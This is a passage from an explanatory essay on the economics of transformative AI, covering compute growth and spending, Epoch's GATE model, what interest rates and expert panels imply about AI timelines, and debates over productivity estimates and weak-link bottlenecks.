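Epoch counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

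Epoch estimates each developer's share of the world's AI compute from whatever evidence is available. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. This implies about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, given the power use and speed of OpenAI's likely mix of chips. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices gives a similar estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

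The leading laboratories have therefore been able to grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. If two of them together start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Quadrupling the total every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips.

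That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. The technology companies leading the buildout have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and it now uses up most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A later Epoch study of Anthropic nevertheless found that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth.

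Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on equipment that loses 30 percent of its value each year, and investors want a 10 percent return. The equipment must then bring in roughly $400 billion of revenue in its first year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. But not all of the required revenue has to come from chatbots and coding agents, because much of the equipment runs advertising systems and other cloud services.

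Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop if spending levels off, since companies could keep adding chips and each new generation would be better. But slower spending growth could still delay predicted advances by years. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them would take 3.4 years to cross if compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. It would take 6.2 years if spending on training stopped growing and only chip performance per dollar improved, and 8.4 years if efficiency gains also slowed to twofold a year because companies had less compute for experiments. These figures leave out any speedup from AI doing the research.

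### GATE

In March 2025 Epoch combined its measurements with growth theory in *GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. GATE is an *integrated assessment model* with three parts. Models of this type, best known from climate economics, link a technical process to the whole economy.

The first turns investment into effective compute. Chips and software each have an ideas production function like Jones's, with research spending as R. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only newly bought chips. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, and the amount of waste heat Earth can absorb sets a final limit.

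The second part turns compute into automation:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, f₀ is the share it can do already, and C is the effective compute of the largest training run. f starts to rise above f₀ when C reaches C₀, and AI can do every task when C reaches T. If f₀ is 10 percent, C₀ is 10^26 and T is 10^36, every tenfold increase in C between C₀ and T automates another 9 percent of all tasks. Running a model for longer on each task can partly make up for less training.

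In the third part, AI workers and people use capital and natural resources to produce output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research. A single planner chooses all investment to maximize people's welfare over time. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation requires.

With GATE's default settings, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, and the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham calls GATE the most explicit economic forecast that allows for strong AI, with full automation in 2034 and a tenfold rise in output by then. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

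In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho consider 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they were surprised that growth could pass 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated. They then added three frictions to the model: investors captured less of the benefit of research, investors saw a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never found other work. Growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation. They concluded that Baumol effects are overrated.

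That conclusion depends on how fast automation happens. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. At that elasticity, in the model of Aghion and colleagues, raising the share of automated tasks from 10 to 30 percent increases output by about 47 percent, assuming plenty of AI workers and a labor share of 60 percent. This is growth of 21 percent a year if the automation takes two years, but 2 percent a year if it takes twenty.

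The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin gave the 2027 projection odds of about one in a thousand in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin doubted that the world could change its housing, clinical trials and politics in two years. Benzell argued that output would have to rise that fast on average across every sector, including mining by hand and low-skilled cleaning. Even the most pessimistic settings they could enter gave 10 percent growth in 2030, so the model couldn't represent a future without a takeoff. Benzell also objected to the model's assumption of a single rational investor, because competing laboratories duplicate one another's training runs. He called the starting share of automated tasks, 10 percent, arbitrary, but Epoch had chosen it to match current spending on compute.

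The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the GATE model for Epoch, praised its treatment of technology and bottlenecks. His main concern was that it holds the relationship between human and AI work fixed, although AI systems that now assist experts might later supervise or replace them. He also pointed out that companies ignore the risks their research creates for others, so they might be investing too much rather than too little.

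The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE was far too conservative. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely, and he argued that the model effectively left out AI systems that do research better or faster than people. GATE also doesn't represent experiments separately, though they are the largest use of research compute in Epoch's own data.

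Actual investment is far below $25 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, since workers earn about $50 trillion a year and automating their work sooner could be worth enormous sums. But they couldn't fully explain the gap. Lowering the returns that investors capture from research barely changed initial investment in the model, and adding investors' doubts about automation reduced it only to 15 percent of world output. GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Investors may not believe that, or may expect regulation, taxes or expensive robots to take much of the profit.

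## Reading timelines from interest rates and expert panels, 2022 to 2026

If investors doubt that AI will automate most work, their doubts should affect long-term interest rates. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to infer the market's AI timelines from *real* (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Basil Halperin, now an economist at the University of Virginia, had traded inflation-linked bonds for a hedge fund and got the idea for the post from a debate with Leopold Aschenbrenner.

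### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

Someone who lends a dollar gives up a dollar of consumption now for 1 + r dollars next year. People who expect to be much richer by then will value the extra money less, so they lend only at a higher rate. People who expect to be dead have no reason to lend at all. Let g be the growth of consumption, ρ impatience, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and γ, as in Jones's work on extinction risk, how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Lending is then just worthwhile when

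1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

For small numbers, this is roughly r = ρ + γg + δ. Without the extinction term δ, economists call it the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. A risk of extinction also raises the rate. If there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies next year, a borrower has the same chance of never repaying, so a fair deal is to borrow $10 and owe $20, which is an interest rate of 100 percent.

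Actual rates were far below these levels. The 30-year real rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6 percent at the end of that year. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 percent.

Chow and colleagues accounted for uncertainty about timelines by giving transformative AI some chance of arriving each year. In their model, when it arrives, there is an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year and a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out.

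| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The predicted rise in interest rates is close to the average yearly chance of transformation, which is just under 7 percent if the chance within ten years is 50 percent. This is because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to someone who is dead or extremely rich, so lenders care mainly about futures in which AI changes little. For the same reason, raising the chance that transformation causes extinction from zero to 100 percent moves the predicted rate under Cotra's forecast only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

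The model's weak point is its baseline. With no chance of transformative AI, it predicts a real rate of 2.8 percent, 1.2 points above the actual rate. This error is as large as the effect of a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Real rates had also risen by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The low rates were strong evidence that investors didn't expect transformative AI within ten years, but weaker evidence that they rejected Cotra's forecast, because the model can't be used to distinguish a 20 percent chance by 2043 from no chance.

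### Evidence from 89 countries

The argument also depends on expected growth raising real rates in practice. Earlier studies had found a weak link or none, but most estimated expected inflation from past inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used inflation-linked bonds where they existed. For a larger sample of 89 countries, it subtracted professional forecasters' inflation expectations from ordinary bond yields.

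Where forecasters expected one percentage point more GDP growth over the next decade, real rates were 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 points higher in the larger sample. Comparing changes over time gave an average effect of about 0.5 points. With an effect of that size, a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth would still add an enormous amount to interest rates, about 15 points, compared with 28 if rates rose one-for-one with growth.

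But expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates and 10 percent of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues also left out cases in which growth forecasts moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that the effect had the same sign when they included these cases. The evidence therefore comes from small changes in expected growth, while the argument concerns a change of 28 percentage points.

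No comparable data exist for extinction risk, so the evidence comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Stock prices would be a worse guide to AI timelines than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, and faster growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. The winning company in AI might also be privately held, or a government might take its profits.

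### Would bond traders know?

Few traders had thought about transformative AI in early 2023. Chow and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that markets usually find information when so much money is at stake. A three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut the value of the $17 trillion in privately held US government bonds by about 12 percent, or $2 trillion. Roughly half of that loss would come from bonds with more than ten years to run, so betting correctly on long-term rates could be worth $1 trillion.

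But such a bet is hard to hold. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a 2025 podcast episode, Halperin acknowledged that markets are worse at pricing distant events. Four years before a US presidential election, hopeless candidates can have surprisingly good odds because few people want to tie up money that long to bet against them. A trader betting against 30-year bonds could lose money for much longer, and the bet would never pay off if AI killed everyone overnight.

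Chow and colleagues suggested that people who expect this should borrow now and spend the money, for example on AI safety, which makes sense even if market prices never correct. This may be good advice for people with that expectation, but it doesn't show that the market price is right.

Traders' ignorance is a weaker objection now. Aschenbrenner's investment fund had reportedly reached $1.5 billion by the time of the podcast, and he has cited the interest-rate paper in predicting that rates will rise as bond traders wake up. The bond manager PIMCO has published its own analysis, *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*

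Other objections concern the link between growth and rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." Trammell has shown that if growth keeps bringing new goods worth buying, an extra dollar can stay valuable no matter how rich people become, so aligned AI would give them no reason to save less. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. And if only a few people expect to get rich, everyone else will keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply to the last point that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30 percent growth would have to benefit most of the economy.

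### Yields fall when new models come out

A more direct test is to see how bond yields move when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors expected AI to bring either a boom or extinction, impressive releases should have raised yields. Instead, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

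Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, to separate good news from bad. Its median date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the releases where the date moved closer. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the chance of seeing a movement this large around random dates was 0.7 percent within 15 trading days and 4 percent within 30. A test that assumes less about how companies choose their release dates gave 3 and 12 percent. One or two events don't account for the pattern, which is much clearer over the shorter period.

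In a standard model with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. These totals are hard to believe because the 30-year real rate rose by about a point between January 2023 and September 2025, so other news would have had to outweigh the releases by a wide margin. It would also be strange for faster AI progress to make investors expect slower growth.

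Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. One comes from Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may end up poorer. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), people race to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

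Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default. In a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. That would fit an explanation based on who captures the gains.

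If any of these explanations is right, low interest rates are much weaker evidence against a coming boom, but extinction risk should still raise rates in all the standard models.

### Long rates in late 2026

Long-term interest rates have since risen a lot. The 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.63 percent in late February to 5.66 percent on October 5, and was 5.23 percent on November 25, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates. By August the 30-year real yield was above 3 percent, close to its highest level since the 2008 financial crisis, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

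If the whole increase from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 reflected transformative AI, the chance of transformation within 30 years would be about one in three. This calculation treats the rise in the rate as the yearly chance of transformation, as Chow and colleagues' model does. But the rise has several other causes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and the US budget deficit is about 6 percent of GDP. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of the rise between February and October is 0.2 points, which would correspond to a 6 percent chance within 30 years.

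High rates are also harder to interpret than low ones, because borrowing to build data centers raises rates whether or not the data centers transform the economy. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March when the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, Halperin said this borrowing was probably already raising rates. He still thought rates ruled out a high probability of explosive growth soon, but said it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5 percent growth.

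### Asking forecasters directly

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for their probabilities instead of inferring them from prices. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the corresponding author of the report on its expert panel. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Over four months and four stages of discussion, the institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons, as Hadshar explains.

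The participants underestimated progress in mathematics. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A few unlikely outcomes were to be expected among the tournament's 172 questions, but the institute also described the results on other AI benchmarks as surprising.

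Its current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, industry and policy experts, economists, superforecasters and the public over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.

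The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives the panel's latest timelines from a survey in April and May. Panelists forecast when more than half the panel would agree that a commercially available AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

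The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047. These dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, so the experts' overall chance is about 40 percent by 2050 and doesn't pass 50 percent until the late 2050s.

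The dates also depend on when panelists will recognize AGI, which could be after it arrives. An earlier question asked panelists to predict the panel's own judgment, and the institute revised its description of the results after outside criticism, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasts of near-term progress quickly went out of date. The survey asked experts to forecast METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed.

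Economists have tended to expect slower progress than AI researchers have. Chow and colleagues cite a survey by Korinek and others in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, though answers depended on how the questions were worded. In a 2023 survey of European economists, 64 percent thought AI would raise global growth to 4–6 percent over the next decade, but many of them said they expected a smaller increase. The rest expected no change.

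The panel's dates imply roughly a 48 percent chance of AGI within 30 years. If AGI always brought either 30 percent growth or extinction, that chance would add about two percentage points to the 30-year real rate in Chow and colleagues' model, far more than ING's estimate of AI's effect on the rate. Investors may be more skeptical than the panel, or they may expect AGI to arrive without explosive growth. Many panelists also seem to expect AGI without explosive growth. On average, experts gave AI only a 35 percent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040.

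## The dispute over small effects and weak links, 2024 to 2026

Many economists who estimated how much AI would add to productivity found small gains. The best-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, whose paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) put the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. TFP measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital.

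### Two answers from one formula

Acemoglu's calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task accounts for 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.1 percent. The total gain is the share of work exposed to AI, times the share of that work worth automating, times the cost saving on each task.

Acemoglu started with a study that found tasks making up 19.9 percent of GDP were exposed to AI. He then used research on computer vision, which found that automation would save firms money in only 23 percent of suitable tasks at current costs. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of GDP. To estimate the savings on those tasks, he averaged two experiments in which AI made customer service workers 14 percent more productive and analysts 40 percent more productive, which gives 27 percent. Because labor is 57 percent of the cost, each task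 gets about 15 percent cheaper. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives 0.7 percent, slightly above the published figure.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got a gain almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that work worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
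| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

About half of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the first row. Acemoglu's source looked at tasks, while Aghion and Bunel's looked at the human abilities that jobs require. Their figure was also a share of tasks, and they assumed that the share of GDP would be similar. They got the 50 percent in the second row by assuming that computing costs fall 22 percent a year. Their higher estimate of the saving draws partly on an experiment in which programmers became 56 percent more productive, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrowly defined.

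Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth, using the lowest and highest inputs they considered reasonable. They also compared AI with earlier technologies, estimating that it would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital boom in the United States around 2000 and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe. The OECD study *Miracle or Myth?* gives a narrower range of 0.25 to 0.6 points.

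All of these estimates treat AI largely as a fixed technology that gradually spreads through the economy. Aghion and Bunel let computing get cheaper, but they held the set of exposed tasks and the saving on each task fixed at estimates from around 2023. They also left out AI's effect on research, which they acknowledged could raise growth permanently, whereas the gains from automating production end once every firm has adopted AI.

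The formula would fail even with better inputs. If AI did every task in the economy and cut labor costs to zero, the first three inputs would all be 100 percent, and the formula would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years, or less than 5 percent a year. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it can't describe an economy in which machines do all the work. Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable for the language models of 2023 but is of little use for predicting the effects of AGI.

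### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has since become more concerned about AI without expecting much more automation. By July 2026 he said that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*. That month he also signed a statement by economists on transformative AI. He had also called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless." In October, in posts collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities," but that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence."

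In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu expected AI to be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years. This is close to his 2024 estimate of 4.6 percent, though replacing work completely is a stricter standard than making it cheaper. He argued that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to take over whole jobs, and that organizations have to change before they can use it well.

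One of his examples is the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already 95 percent accurate in 1997. Because of a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems, consumers got almost no benefit for two decades. The example shows how long a working technology can go unused, but it is a weaker guide to AI systems that can write software, since they could help with some of the work of integrating themselves into a business.

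### Unlimited supply of one input

A stronger argument for gradual change grants that AI may become extraordinarily good at many tasks. It relies on σ, the elasticity of substitution, being below 1. With σ at 0.5 and two equally weighted inputs, the constant-elasticity formula simplifies to

Y = 2KL / (K + L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. Increasing K a thousandfold raises output to 1.998. Even an unlimited supply of K only doubles output, because the economy still has the same amount of L.

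Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general version. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, and AI starts to supply those tasks without limit. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The next table applies this formula to software, to cognitive work and to all labor.

| Tasks in unlimited supply | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
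|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| Cognitive work | One-third | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| All labor | Two-thirds | 1.6× | 3× | 27× |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, doing all cognitive work for free would raise GDP by just 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites this figure in arguing that AI will add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

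But the 19 percent figure, like Davidson's earlier fourfold figure, depends on the assumption that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the workers already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. If the stock of equipment also doubled, output would be 2.4 times its old level. These gains are still finite, but an economy that achieved them within ten years would grow about 4 percent a year in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

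Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ includes the share of income that goes to computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The pattern fits Baumol's cost disease and is what a σ below 1 predicts for machines that keep doing the same tasks. AI that takes over new tasks could still increase its share of income.

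### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti also asked how much of past growth came from automation. They used official US data on private business from 1950 to 2023 and on agriculture from 1950 to 2021, along with data on computers, software, motor vehicles and retail trade from 1987 to 2017.

These data don't show which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with high labor costs first.

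Their main equation splits productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital share × machines' lead

General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at the tasks they do. For private business, the numbers are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people, but it also depended on machines taking over more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth would not have happened, assuming machines and people still improved as fast as they actually did. Machines would have done those tasks very cheaply, and their share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of reaching 42 percent.

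The weak point is ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti report that if the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum lead for machines in private business would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. General improvement could then account for almost all productivity growth. They plan to repeat the measurement many times, but this won't correct a mistake that ChatGPT makes consistently.

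### A slow start to an explosion

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and the added output funds more research. In their ideas production function, they set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy.

If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth per person rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones updated the figures in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), in which growth in this second scenario reaches 13 percent.

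Later growth depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite at a finite date, which comes before 2060 in the computer-industry scenario. In the slower scenario, the different futures look the same for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth data couldn't be used to tell which one was coming.

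Jones and Tonetti also consider an intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in this case slowly climbs to 19 percent a year. By their approximate formula, growth explodes if machines initially take over more than 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and they estimate the actual rate at 1.7 percent. The slow start is therefore a much firmer result than the distant outcome, because a tiny error in ChatGPT's estimates could change the latter.

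### How quickly can weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti's critics mostly object to their assumptions about the speed of automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Even Jones's fast scenario starts by automating only 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. At that rate, automating half of them would take 17 years, although the rate rises over time. The forum essay that extrapolated METR's benchmark projected that the share of tasks beyond AI's abilities would halve every six months.

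Jones and Tonetti count tasks that firms have automated, while the benchmark measures what AI could do if someone used it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists taking weak links seriously. But both sides could accept a σ of 0.3 and still expect very different growth, because σ doesn't determine how soon the last tasks will be automated.

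Some economists now expect rapid progress in AI but still forecast moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe the explosion in capabilities predicted by technologists is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. For comparison, they cite Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent, and an Anthropic researcher who advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. Their forecast is well below these but far above Acemoglu's estimate.

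Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward. Every link in the chain has to work to produce something valuable, but breaking just one can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### The workshops of September 2025

By September 2025, economists were holding meetings on transformative AI. The organizers of a Stanford conference gave authors an ambitious and provocative assignment. Yet Tom Cunningham wrote of that month's workshops that economists tended to avoid the hypothetical of human-level AI. Even Jones's paper on how much to spend on reducing extinction risk got a muted response.

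Economists' methods help explain this reluctance. Acemoglu's formula requires measured cost savings, and nobody can run an experiment to measure them for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Economists can use historical data instead, but these data point toward moderate growth because rich countries have grown steadily for so long. An economist who expects weak links to limit growth for decades may also see little use in studying what happens after they are gone.

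None of this is a good reason to ignore the possibility of human-level AI. Jones and Tonetti used the same historical data and the same weak links, and still worked out what would follow if machines eventually did everything. Economists can study human-level AI without believing it is likely, just as they study financial crises that may never happen. Those who avoided the subject left the scenario that most worries AI safety researchers to people with less training in economics.

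Cunningham also criticized AI researchers for ignoring *frictions*, the costs and delays between inventing something and using it widely. Early electric factories, for example, kept their machines lined up along a central shaft, as water-powered factories had. They became much more productive only when each machine got its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor, about thirty years after the technology was invented. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the DARPA race of 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one part of their job.

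Frictions of this kind matter less inside an AI company, because it doesn't have to persuade customers or rebuild factories before its own researchers can use a new model. The company may still run short of chips or have to wait for experiments, but those limits have to be measured in AI research itself, since the history of electricity or radiology offers little evidence about them.

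## Estimating whether automated AI research would accelerate, 2024 to 2025

Economists' best-known estimates of β are for whole economies and chip makers, but a software intelligence explosion depends on whether the return to research in AI software, λ/β, is above 1. Even a high return may not be enough if research also needs a lot of computing power for experiments.

### Returns in chess engines and other software

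The quickest way to estimate the return is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This works only if both have grown steadily for a long time. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the open-source chess engine Stockfish to show how far off this estimate can be. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform, and efficiency by playing strength, counting about 99 extra rating points as a doubling.

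Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and the number of tests grew 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 measurements instead gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83, just below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. With those exponents, each doubling of efficiency under automated research would take 6 percent longer than the one before. The threshold is little more than one standard error above the estimate.

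The same method gives a return of about 0.25 for the US economy, close to the one-third that Bloom and colleagues found. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 years of data give about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The economy-wide β of about 3, which Jones and Tonetti used in their projections, therefore depends on assuming that research effort drives productivity.

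For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They combined it with the number of people publishing in each field and very loose starting assumptions.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research, λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
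| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The only range entirely above 1 is for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Erdil and colleagues based the doubling time behind it on a paper's abstract, which says that algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. They took this to mean a doubling every two years, as in Moore's law.

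### From returns to an explosion

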